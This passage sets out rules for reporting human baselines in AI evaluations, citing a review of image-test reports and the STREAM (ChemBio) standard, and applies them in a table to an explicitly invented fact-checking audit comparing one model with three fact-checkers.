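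Researchers often leave out information readers need to judge a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviews 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of these mentioned a time limit for participants.

Other fields have useful reporting rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A report without a human baseline has to explain why. For models that act as judges, Ayyagari proposes at least five runs, a confidence interval for the flip rate, and results from more than one judge.

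The table applies these rules to fact-checking, with entries for the invented audit:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the claims and mix of verdicts | 400 claims that users submitted in one month; fact-checkers judged 40% true, 22% mixed and 38% false |
| Model version, date, prompt and settings | One fixed version, tested over two days at the company's default temperature |
| Evidence available | The same saved web pages for the model and the humans, with published verdicts on the claims removed |
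| Human raters and their working conditions | Three fact-checkers with newsroom experience, working alone, with up to 30 minutes per claim |
| Definition of each measure | Share of matching pairs, averaged over claims; five runs of the model |
| Agreement within and between groups | Humans 64%, model and human 60%, model runs 92%, each with a chance-corrected figure and an interval |
| Polar disagreement | Humans 6%, model and human 9%, model runs 1% |
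| Refusals and unclear answers | Number for the model and for each human, and whether they count as mismatches |
| Accuracy | Share of correct verdicts on claims with a definite answer |
| Acceptable shortfall, with reasons | 5 points, chosen before the test; the interval of −9 to +1 does not meet it |
| Missing baselines | No fact-checker judged the claims twice, so the 92% has no human counterpart |
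| Data | Every verdict from every run and every fact-checker, so that others can recalculate the results |
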